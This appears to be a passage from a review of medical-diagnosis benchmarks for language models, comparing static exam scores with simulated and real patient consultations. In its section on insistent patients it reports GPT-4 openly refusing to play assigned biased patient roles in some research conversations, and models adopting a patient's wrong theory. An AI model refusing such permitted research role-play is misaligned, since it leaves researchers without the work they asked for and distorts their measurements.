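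These comparisons don't show whether the gain came from better questions or from extra medical training, since rewarding the model for its diagnosis and treatment also teaches it medicine. The same system simulated the patients in training and in the test, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to one style of patient. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model also scored higher than the original on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations, but that test grades whole replies for qualities such as communication as well as accuracy.

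### Doctor-R1 before and after training

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 simulated consultations. A model judge rates every turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. The reward for a turn is normally a weighted average of these ratings, but it is set to −1 if the safety rating is negative, and to −0.75 if the reasoning or accuracy rating is negative. At the end of the consultation, a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a partially correct one 0.5. The model also receives two relevant, highly rated examples from a store of its past consultations before it replies.

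On MAQuE, the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, Doctor-R1 diagnosed 36% of cases correctly after one turn, 51% after three, 58% after five and 60% after ten. GPT-4.1 rose from 33% after one turn to 60% after ten. The untrained Qwen3-8B reached 49%. Doctor-R1 reached 52% without the rewards for each turn and 56% without the store of past consultations.

The version without the store uncovered 34.5% of the relevant information, only a percentage point more than the untrained model, but its accuracy was 7 points higher. It must have found facts that were more useful or made better use of them. Gong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having GPT-5 make every diagnosis. However, Qwen3-8B's 49% here is so far below its result in their experiment that the set-ups evidently differ.

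The static scores, each from 200 questions, improved more. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 83.5% on MedQA and from 70% to 85% on medical questions from MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. These gains are too large to be due to chance. Lai and colleagues conclude that the training strengthened the model's medical knowledge as well as its consultation skills.

The training may improve static scores for reasons other than better questioning. Reasoning and medical accuracy each carry more weight in the reward than information gathering, which accounts for 0.8 of a total weight of 6.2. Some of the training material also included reasoning written by another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A model could learn medicine from the reward and the written reasoning even if its questions never improved.

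Part of the rise may also come from how the answers were marked. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 20.5% on the same MMLU questions, which is below chance. It did well on the full records in *MedRoundsQA*, so its low score here probably reflects a fault in how its answers were read. If the marking also missed some of the untrained Qwen3-8B's correct answers, training in a fixed answer format would have raised the score by itself.

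The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, measure consultations and HealthBench scores, so they don't settle whether training a model to ask also improves its static scores. One of them is also hard to interpret because the same thirteen HealthBench scores are listed for two versions, one trained with an older algorithm and the other with a simpler way of choosing past examples. Neither change can therefore be credited with the difference.

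A suitable control would be a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same cases, with the same rewards for accuracy and reasoning, but shown the complete case from the start. If Doctor-R1 still did better than this copy on MedQA, practice at asking questions would be the likely reason.

The model may also have adapted to its training set-up. Qwen3-8B played the doctor, the patient and the judge, and on a sample of 40 cases the judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of physicians (about 0.24). The gain on MAQuE is more convincing because MAQuE uses other simulated patients.

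### The same diagnostician before and after training

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *MedDDC-Eval*, come closest to separating skill at asking questions from skill at diagnosis. They trained Qwen3-32B on 912 Chinese hospital cases, rewarding it for its diagnosis and for covering questions that medical annotators had listed as important. They tested the model before and after training on 170 other cases, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. In one condition the model made its own diagnosis, and in the other DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed from the same interviews. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed and wrong extra diagnoses.

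| Cases | Diagnostician | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | the model itself | 26.5 | 40.4 | 13.9 |
| Hospital records | DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| Online consultations | the model itself | 29.6 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| Online consultations | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 did not change, so its gain of 11.5 points on the hospital records must come from better interviews. This is good evidence that training can improve questioning enough to improve the diagnosis. On the online consultations, it gained only 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 5.8, which is compatible with no improvement. Yet the trained model's coverage of the listed questions rose almost as much there (7.9 points) as on the hospital records (9.1 points). The training cases came from hospital records too, so the model may have learned which questions help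 diagnose that kind of case.

The model's own diagnoses improved more than DeepSeek-V3's on both sets, by 2.4 and 4.9 points. Training therefore probably also improved its ability to diagnose from a finished interview, which is what a static test measures. The differences are small, and they compare interviews from before training with interviews from after it. A stronger test would have the model diagnose from the same interviews before and after training.

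Zhang and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. On the online consultations, a model trained without the diagnosis reward covered 5.4 points more of the listed questions than the untrained model. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 35.3 when diagnosing from that model's interviews, compared with 39.8 from the untrained model's. A model trained without the coverage reward also covered more of the questions than the untrained model but led to a lower diagnosis score. Each version was trained only once, so another run might turn out differently.

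In the same test, Doctor-R1 had the lowest coverage of the eight models on the hospital records, at 40.3. Baichuan-M2, which it had beaten on diagnostic accuracy in MAQuE, scored 46.3. Its training may have transferred poorly to a new simulated patient. But Doctor-R1 was also by far the smallest of the open models, and the comparison didn't include Qwen3-8B without that training, so the low coverage can't be attributed to the training.

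### From medical text to consultation

Researchers can also do the reverse, training a model on medical text and exam questions and then testing it in consultations. Lai and colleagues report both static and interactive scores for several models.

| Model | Further training | MedQA | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 63.5% | 49% | 33.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | medical text and questions | 77.5% | 45% | 30.0% |
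| UltraMedical-8B | medical text and questions | 75.0% | 52% | 25.1% |
| DoctorAgent-RL | consultations | 58.0% | 50% | 35.4% |
| Doctor-R1 | consultations | 83.5% | 60% | 38.5% |

Med42-v2 and UltraMedical answer far more exam questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, but they uncover less about the patient and diagnose about as many cases. DoctorAgent-RL has the lowest MedQA score in the table, yet it uncovers more about the patient than either of them. The table has no score for Qwen2.5-7B, the model DoctorAgent-RL started from, so the low score doesn't show that consultation training harmed its medical knowledge.

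Med42-v2 and UltraMedical also started from Llama models, so they may have inherited their weak interviewing. The same problem arises with the 70-billion-parameter medical models in *MedDDC-Eval*. UltraMedical covered slightly more of the listed questions than the untrained Qwen3-32B, and HuatuoGPT-o1 covered slightly fewer. The general-purpose GPT-5.4 covered far more than either medical model.

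EviMed's comparison of Meditron3-8B with its own base model avoids this difficulty. Meditron3-8B, which had extra clinical training, lost much more accuracy than the base model when moved from the static test to the interactive one. This shows that a gain in static accuracy needn't carry over to consultation, but one pair of models can't establish that training on medical text makes a model worse at interviewing. By contrast, Sanghvi and colleagues improved GPT-4o's consultations with better prompts that added no medical knowledge.

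## How the tests themselves widen or hide the gap

The gathering loss is the difference between two scores, and changing the benchmark can change either score even when the model stays the same. Benchmarks differ in their cases, their simulated patients, their handling of requests for medical tests that nobody performed, and their grading. Some of these differences shift scores by as much as the gathering loss itself.

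### Case texts written after the diagnosis

The writers of most cases already know the diagnosis, so they know which details matter. A doctor who writes up the man with chest pain after finding the clot will mention the flight. The nurse who first saw him may have noted only his complaint, pulse and blood pressure.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao measured how much easier the later kind of text makes the diagnosis. Their audit, HindAudit, uses 27,489 emergency admissions to one US hospital across 50 common diagnosis groups. For 1,053 of these patients, four models read different texts about the same admission and picked the most likely diagnosis group, without asking questions or ordering tests.

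| Text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% |
| Reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The reconstruction includes the complaint, the first measurements, such as pulse and pain score, and the patient's allergies, past illnesses and family history. A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries from the later records, following the instructions of an existing benchmark. A filter then rejected any summary that stated the diagnosis. The choice of text alone changed accuracy by 14 to 20 points, about as much as moving from a static to an interactive test does in many studies.

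When Zhu, Li and Mao deleted diagnostic terms from every text, all the scores fell by 3 to 5 points, but the summaries still led the reconstruction by 14.8 points, compared with 14.2 before. Disease names that the filter missed therefore don't explain the difference. The useful words were mostly descriptions of symptoms. For pulmonary embolism, a simple word-counting program relied partly on "pleuritic" (used for pain that gets worse on breathing in), a word that a filter for disease names wouldn't remove.

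The narrative form of the summaries contributed little, since rewriting the reconstruction as a story raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The differences reappeared in 1,091 other patients from the same hospital, at 11.1 points for the summaries and 18.1 for the discharge histories. But their size depends on the instructions, as one model's gain from the discharge history fell from 20.7 points to 7.1 when the prompt was worded differently.

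Zhu, Li and Mao call these differences an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The hospital's database has no record of the history that the emergency doctor took when the patient arrived, so the reconstruction lacks it too. If a summary mentions black stools, the patient may have told the first doctor about them, or the summary's writer may have picked them out later because they pointed to the bleeding that doctors eventually found. Only the second is hindsight, but the 14 points include both, and the data can't be used to separate them.

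In a static test, the model gets the full benefit of a text like this. It also benefits in an interactive test, because the simulated patient usually answers from the same text. The file on the man with chest pain mentions the flight because its writer knew it mattered, so the simulated patient can answer a question about travel. Some interactive tests also open with a summary of this kind.

HindAudit tested that second arrangement with six models, which could order up to eight examinations before naming a diagnosis. They averaged 30.7% when they started from the reconstruction, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. Only two neighbouring models swapped ranks between the reconstruction and the summary. An evaluator could therefore use either text to find the best of these models, but the summaries would overstate how well all of them would perform when a patient arrives.

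In the five models that took part in both experiments, the summary raised scores by an average of 14.7 points when they had to answer at once and 7.4 points when they could order examinations first. The second gain was smaller probably because the examination results supplied some of the same information. A text written with hindsight can therefore raise both scores and still widen the gap between them. None of these models interviewed a patient, so the size of the effect may differ in a consultation.

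### Patients who say too much

A simulated patient can reveal facts that the doctor hasn't asked about. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how a typical simulated patient answers when the doctor asks what brings him in. He describes his chest pain, how long he has had it, how bad it is and where it spreads, then adds his blood pressure, his diabetes, the doses of his medicines and his father's death from a heart attack. The paper's own simulated patient says that his chest hurts, and mentions his father's heart only when the doctor asks about the family.

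Schlager and colleagues compared the simulators with 30 recorded primary-care visits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to see which was more realistic. The earlier simulators released most of the case near the start, while the new one released it at about the pace of the real patients. This also affected the models' scores on a test of contextual care, which means taking a patient's circumstances into account. With the new simulator, the models' error rate was closest to that of the real visits. The earlier ones made the task too easy by giving the answer without being asked.

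Nine clinicians also rated 540 conversations without knowing which were real. They judged 75% of those with the new simulator realistic, at most 30% of those with the earlier simulators, and only 47% of the real visits. Since more than half of the real visits failed this test, it is a poor measure of how closely a simulator resembles a patient, and the comparisons of pace and error rate are better evidence.

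*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) also lists oversharing among the most common faults of patients played by language models. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives its patients different personalities, language skills, memories and degrees of confusion, but according to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), their replies still often contain enough detail for a diagnosis. *Think Like a Doctor* therefore changes the simulator so that patients with a good memory recall their past illnesses but describe their present symptoms vaguely, and talkative patients hide the gaps in their accounts with irrelevant detail. Clinicians found the altered patients more realistic.

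The usual checks on a simulated patient can miss oversharing. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 conversations. They judged whether each reply agreed with the patient's record and whether a real patient could plausibly have said it. 93.8% of replies passed the second check. A simulated patient that recited the record a few sentences at a time might pass both. To detect oversharing, an evaluator has to measure how much of the record the simulated patient has revealed after each turn, and how much of that the model asked for.

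An overly talkative patient narrows the gap because the interactive test then resembles the static one. This is clearest in the consultations that Zuo and colleagues ran with an unbiased patient, where accuracy hardly fell.

### Patients who don't know, and tests that nobody ordered

Simulated patients can also have the opposite fault of being unable to answer a reasonable question. The man with chest pain would know whether one of his legs had swollen, but if the file doesn't mention his legs, a simulated patient that isn't allowed to invent anything has to say "I don't know". Sanghvi and colleagues' simulated patients gave this reply to about 60% of the questions in most versions of MeDxAgent.

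The file in a static test is missing the same information, but this doesn't put the model at a disadvantage. In an interactive test, asking about a missing detail uses up a turn, and the model doesn't get a negative finding that a real patient could have supplied. This widens the gap between static and interactive scores, especially when the turn limit is tight. There may also be a small effect in the other direction. The file contains mainly what its writer thought worth recording, so a model could learn that a question is probably relevant if it gets a real answer. No study here separates the two effects.

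Ordering medical tests raises the same difficulty. For example, a model may order a CT scan of the lung arteries to check for an embolism when the man's file contains no result for that scan. Benchmarks solve this in three ways.

- In *Hx2Dx*, the program replies that the scan is unavailable, and the model has to rely on the history.
- In EviMed, any test missing from the file comes back as "normal". A normal scan would be strong evidence against a clot, so the model would have a good reason to abandon the correct diagnosis.
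- In the test that Nori and colleagues used for MAI-DxO, a language model with access to the whole file, including the diagnosis, invents a result that fits the case. The scan would show the clot and settle the matter.

Ordering the same sensible scan therefore gives the model no information under the first rule, misleading information under the second and the answer under the third. The static score is the same under all three because the complete file never includes the scan. The first two rules therefore widen the gap between the static and interactive scores, and the third narrows it.

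Returning results only for the tests that the real doctors ordered can also give the diagnosis away. *DYNAMICDX* avoids this by inventing the missing results, but the invented results need checking.

Zhu, Li and Mao tested whether a program that is told the diagnosis leaks it through the blood and urine results it invents, as many developers worry it will. They used classifiers trained on real results to guess the diagnosis from invented ones. Telling the program the diagnosis improved the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The kind of program made a larger difference. General language models that only followed instructions produced results with 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in the real ones, depending on the model and the classifier, while programs trained on hospital records kept 70% to 84%.

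Results that carry less information overall can still help a model. In 175 cases of conditions usually diagnosed with such tests, the larger of two models included the right diagnosis in its top five more often with invented results than with the patient's real ones, by 8.0 percentage points. Its first choice was right only 1.7 points more often, which could be chance.

Zhu, Li and Mao suggest that the program made patients too typical. Real patients often have a normal result where the textbook result is abnormal. When given the full history and the diagnosis, the program changed 61% of these normal results to the expected abnormal ones, compared with 39% when given only the complaint. A model that looks for one or two textbook signs would therefore find them more often in the test than at a bedside. The researchers chose this group of cases after the main test and didn't correct for the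 number of comparisons, so the result is a reason to check other simulators, but it can't support a general correction to scores. Scans and tissue reports, which a program writes as free text, could reveal more about the diagnosis than laboratory values do.

### Changing the program that plays the patient

If a simulated patient's habits affect the score, changing the model that plays the patient should change the score. Schmidgall and colleagues tested this in *AgentClinic*, keeping GPT-4 as the doctor. The doctor diagnosed 52% of the cases correctly when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. The researchers think GPT-4 gave more detailed answers as the patient. The margin of error on the 52% is about 3 points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

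*PULSE-CARE*, a 2026 audit by Dutta and colleagues, found that scores change substantially when a different simulator plays the patient, as Zhu, Li and Mao report. An interactive score therefore reflects both the doctor and the simulated patient, and holds only for that simulator. The full-information score involves no patient, so any change in the interactive score changes the gathering loss by the same amount. If GPT-4's static score on these cases were 80%, for example, an interactive score of 52% with one patient would mean a loss of 28 points, and a score of 46% with another would mean a loss of 34.

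Human interviewers show a similar effect. Yanagita (2026), in *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, had 48 Japanese medical students interview both a physician playing a patient and a text-based patient run by GPT-4o. Each student took the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, in both forms and in random order. Two specialists rated the interviews, and the students averaged 23.9 points with the physician and 22.7 with the program. The 1.2-point difference is about 0.7 of the standard deviation between students, and their ability can hardly have changed in the few days between interviews. The program's behaviour may not be the cause, because a typed conversation also lacks tone of voice and facial expression.

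Changing the simulated user can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents outside medicine and found that the agents failed in different ways with simulated users than with human ones. If this holds for patients, adjusting scores by a fixed number of points can't correct for the simulated patient. An evaluator can run the same cases with two or three simulated patients and report the range of scores, and a gap smaller than that range is weak evidence about the model.

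### Patients who push a diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues also repeated their 1,273 exam cases with a simulated patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis. For each case, a language model picked the most misleading of the question's three wrong answers. The patient argued for that answer throughout the consultation, stressing the symptoms that fitted and playing down the others. The patient had instructions not to leave anything out, so the model being tested should still have had the facts it needed.

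Each model's accuracy was 7 to 39 points lower than in its own consultations with the neutral patient. In another condition, o1-mini replaced the interviewer in making the diagnosis, working from the finished conversations.

| Interviewer | Own diagnosis, neutral patient | Own diagnosis, insistent patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, neutral patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, insistent patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
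| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5's final accuracy was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, but its errors weren't random. It chose the patient's own theory in 81% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the patient least often, still did so in 47% of its errors.

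Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered it for four of the six models.

The o1-mini columns show how accurately o1-mini diagnosed from transcripts of GPT-3.5's conversations. When the patient was insistent, o1-mini was right in 63.7% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 25.0%, so the conversations contained enough information for many more correct diagnoses than GPT-3.5 made. Zuo and colleagues count this as recovering 99% of the accuracy that GPT-3.5 lost to the patient's bias, but part of the recovery comes from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. With GPT-3.5's neutral conversations, o1-mini scored 78.5%, so the patient's insistence still lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points.

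The questioning also mattered. When o1-mini held the consultations itself, the insistent patient lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. When it diagnosed from the other models' conversations, it lost 5.5 to 14.8 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker interviewers reinforce the patient's story, which then passes through the written record to whoever makes the diagnosis.

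A patient who insists on their own theory of the illness widens the gap when the test is compared with an ordinary static question. This patient withholds nothing, so the further drop in performance shouldn't count as poor information gathering. The test is also severe, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge. Many real patients hold their theories less firmly, or merely emphasise one symptom.

The measured effect also depends on how well the simulated patient follows its instructions, because a doctor model can look resistant to a bias that the patient never expressed. In *AgentClinic*, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 52% to 48% when patients were instructed to show various cognitive biases. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes declined such roles. It openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations when they instructed it to show a gender bias.

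### Grading the answers

A model judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong diagnoses that it accepts and $\beta$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $A$, the measured accuracy is

$$A' = (1-\beta)A + \alpha(1-A) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)A$$

If both error rates are the same in the static and interactive tests, the constant $\alpha$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gap is

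$$G' = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,G$$

If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones on both the static and interactive tests, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 17. Judging errors always shrink the gap when their rates are the same on both tests.

But grading errors can affect one test more than the other. Suppose the true scores are 80% on the static test and 60% on the interactive one, and the judge grades the static answers perfectly but rejects a tenth of the correct interactive answers because they are long and hedged. The interactive score falls to 54%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 26. A lenient judge that accepts answers like "possibly a clot, possibly a strain" would narrow the gap instead.

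Few studies measure judges closely enough to correct for this. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain care to patients leaving hospital, compared its judge with physicians using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On one of its main scores, the judge agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.69), but on another score it fell well short (0.62 against 0.82). The judge also reported harm too often. These figures may not apply to matching a diagnosis to a reference, which is a narrower task. For a test of diagnosis, an evaluator could have doctors regrade a sample from each condition and estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately.

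Small tests can use people throughout. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients and decided during the conversation whether a question was good enough to draw out a fact the patient was holding back. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the written records, with signs of the AI system removed, so impressions of the live conversation could not affect the grades.

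The same formula applies to multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options has the same effect as a judge with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, so a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 15. The gap should narrow further with real models, because they don't guess at random and the options also guide their questions. But giving options only in the static test widens the gap, as happened with o1 on the *JAMA* cases.

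The effect of partial credit, which *Hx2Dx* gives and MeDxAgent's judge does not, is harder to predict. A model that has found only some of the evidence can often name the right group of diseases but not the exact one. If this makes interactive answers vaguer, the gap will be smaller with partial credit than under a strict rule. The effect may be small in ROUNDS-Bench, where many of the lost cases went straight from correct to wrong. Reporting the exact and partial rates separately for both conditions would show how large the effect is in any given test.

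### Published and unusual cases

Models may have memorised published cases during training, which probably widens the gap by raising static scores more than interactive ones. A static prompt repeats much of the published text, so the case is easy to recognise. An interactive test starts with a brief complaint such as "chest pain for two days", which matches thousands of cases. If a model did recognise a case from its opening, however, it could request the decisive medical test at once, which would narrow the gap.

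New cases avoid the problem, but they usually differ in other ways too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, built a test called DyReMe by altering existing cases. Their system picks a disease that resembles the correct one and adds a misleading detail that points towards it, such as a past illness or the patient's own wrong diagnosis. It then rewrites the case in everyday language and inserts a false health rumour. In one example, a patient with inflamed sinuses believes he has gum disease.

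All eleven models scored lower on the altered cases, with relative losses of 8% to 15%. The score is the average of how often the correct disease came first, in the top three and in the top five. GPT-5's score fell from 73.8 to 67.7.

Zhang, Li and colleagues present DyReMe partly as a remedy for scores inflated by exposure to the questions in training, but the drop in scores doesn't measure that inflation. A model that had never seen the original cases would also do worse on the altered ones, because they contain traps. When the researchers left the traps out, the questions became considerably easier. GPT-5 scored 74.3 on versions made by another method, which mostly rewords the original questions. If it had depended on remembering their exact wording, it should have scored lower on these versions. It could still have remembered which symptoms went with which disease, since rewording doesn't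 change that.

DyReMe asks each question in a single message, so it lowers only the static score. An evaluator who compared it with consultations involving a plain-spoken, neutral patient would find a smaller gap than with the original cases. DyReMe also shows that a patient's mistaken theory can mislead a model without any conversation. A fair comparison would include the same theory in both tests.

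To isolate the effect of training exposure, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on equally difficult cases from before and after a model's training cutoff. If the static score fell more than the interactive one on the newer cases, exposure would be widening the gap.

The choice of cases matters even when all of them are new to the model. In HindAudit, the benefit of a benchmark-style summary varied greatly with the disease. The summary raised accuracy over the reconstruction by 48 points for a blocked intestine and 34 for a stroke caused by a blocked artery, both of which doctors usually confirm with a scan. For headache it lowered accuracy by 7 points. Each group had only 10 to 31 patients, so the individual figures are rough, but a well-written summary would clearly help more on a test made up mostly of blocked-intestine cases than on one made up mostly of headache cases.

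Journals tend to publish cases because they are unusual. Asking about the heart first makes sense when a clinic patient has chest pain, but in journal cases it uses up turns on diseases that are rarely the answer. The static test involves no questioning, so unusual cases may widen the gap by penalising sensible questions in the interactive test. Diseases that the model can't recognise even from the complete file narrow the gap, because it misses them on both tests. Which effect is larger probably varies between collections, so the gap measured on journal cases can't be assumed to match the gap on ordinary patients.

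## What happens with real patients and users

A simulated patient can only answer from its file. If the man with chest pain were real, he could answer questions the case writer hadn't thought of, but he might also forget the flight or give a careful question a one-word reply. Scores could therefore be lower or higher with simulated patients than with real ones, and only studies with people can show which.

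### Written histories and vertigo clinics

*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a static and an interactive evaluation, both on vertigo and dizziness. This field suits a model that can only talk, because the diagnosis depends heavily on the patient's account of when the attacks come, how long they last and what sets them off.

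In the first phase, ten models and five senior specialists read the same 227 written histories and could not ask questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 did best, ranking the correct diagnosis first in 69.6% of cases. The specialists' majority vote was correct in 63.9%, and the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, which Lu and colleagues later used in the clinics, scored 65.6%.

In the second phase, DeepSeek-R1 questioned 176 outpatients at five centres in China. A nurse read each question aloud from a tablet and typed in the patient's answer, leaving out only filler words and self-corrections. A typical consultation took 12 questions and 9 minutes. The model's diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 140 patients, or 79.5%.

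The reference was the treating doctor's final diagnosis, made without seeing the model's answer. The doctor could also use the results of a physical examination, hearing and balance tests and scans, which the model did not receive. To check the reference, another specialist rediagnosed 40 of the patients from their full records and agreed with the treating doctor on 35. The two doctors agreed on all ten patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, in which certain head movements set off short spells of spinning, but on only seven of the ten with vestibular migraine, which no single test can confirm. The model also did better on positional vertigo, with 43 of 44 correct, than on vestibular migraine, with 32 of 45. Some of its errors on migraine may therefore be in cases where two doctors would also disagree.

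DeepSeek-R1 thus scored 14 points higher when it had to ask questions, the opposite of what happens in nearly all the simulated tests. But Lu and colleagues warn against attributing the gain to the conversation, because the two phases differed in many other ways.

| | Written histories | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 138 patients' questionnaires and 89 cases invented by specialists | 176 outpatients |
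| Information | a fixed questionnaire with about 30 clinical items | answers to the model's own questions |
| Answer | a ranking of listed diagnoses | a diagnosis in the model's own words |
| Reference | the patient's final diagnosis, or the one assigned to the invented case | the treating doctor's final diagnosis |
| Share of cases with one of the four main disorders | 73% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | 65.6% | 79.5% |

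These differences made the clinic cases easier to diagnose in some ways and harder in others. The clinics saw fewer rare disorders, and Lu and colleagues left out 14 patients whose doctors had reached no firm diagnosis, who were probably among the hardest. But a list that always contains the right answer makes the written task easier, and models generally did better on the invented histories than on real questionnaires.

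The written histories also don't give a full-information score, because a real patient knows things that a 30-item questionnaire doesn't cover. A conversation could therefore produce a better history than the questionnaire. To find out whether it did here, researchers would have to test the model on the same patients with both, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

Accuracy also varied between centres, from 62.7% to 88.9%. The lowest-scoring centre had no patients with positional vertigo, the easiest disorder for the model, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among patients with one form of long-lasting dizziness, the model was right about all eight at the coordinating centre but only nine of 18 at the lowest-scoring one. The average of 79.5% may therefore not hold in another clinic, especially one without a nurse to type the answers.

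### AMIE in a primary care clinic

Google's AMIE, a system built to interview patients, first matched primary care doctors, and in some respects did better, in OSCE-style trials with patient actors. But the doctors in those trials had to work by text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Schaekermann (2026) reports in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of AMIE in a primary care clinic in October 2026.

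The patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. The clinic sent the conversation and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment.

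A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No chat had to be stopped. The supervisor added something three times, once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had put that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75% and among its top seven in 90%. Other doctors, who didn't know which list came from whom, rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. The clinicians had more information, since they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's chat.

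The clinicians' access to the chat also makes the reference diagnosis less reliable. A test confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases. In the others, the diagnosis rested on clinical judgement, often that of a clinician who had received AMIE's suggestions and may have been influenced by them. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, although this could be chance.

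The study had no static test, so it can't show how much accuracy AMIE lost by having to ask questions. But AMIE keeps a working list of diagnoses with probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade these lists so they could follow each conversation turn by turn. They counted a conversation as successful if the correct diagnosis was at the top of AMIE's list at the end, which happened in 55 conversations.

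After the first turn, AMIE's list was much more accurate in the successful conversations than in the 43 unsuccessful ones. It then improved in the successful conversations, but in the others it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Yet AMIE became more confident in both groups, and the entropy of its list fell by a similar amount in each. A rule that ends questioning once the model is confident, like MeDxAgent's 95% rule, would therefore have been a poor guide to whether AMIE was right.

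Brodeur and colleagues compare the unsuccessful conversations to premature closure in doctors. That is possible, but the same pattern could arise without any fault in the questioning. If a patient has an illness that only a blood test can identify, AMIE will start with a poor list and no question will improve it. Sorting conversations by their result also produces part of the pattern, because a conversation that starts badly and improves enough counts as successful. The analysis shows that more turns don't always help, but it doesn't show that better questions would have made the unsuccessful conversations succeed.

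### When the patient leads the conversation

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health type a question, get no structured interview, and decide for themselves what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, including a pulmonary embolism and a bleed around the brain, and imagined being the patient. They had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

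Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four doctors drew up.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5%. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

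GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 68.6%. About 26 percentage points of accuracy were therefore lost because the model never named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 health conversations, found that real chatbot users also leave out context without meaning to. In Bean and colleagues' study, the model also gave conflicting advice to two participants who described the bleed around the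 brain in very similar words, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail.

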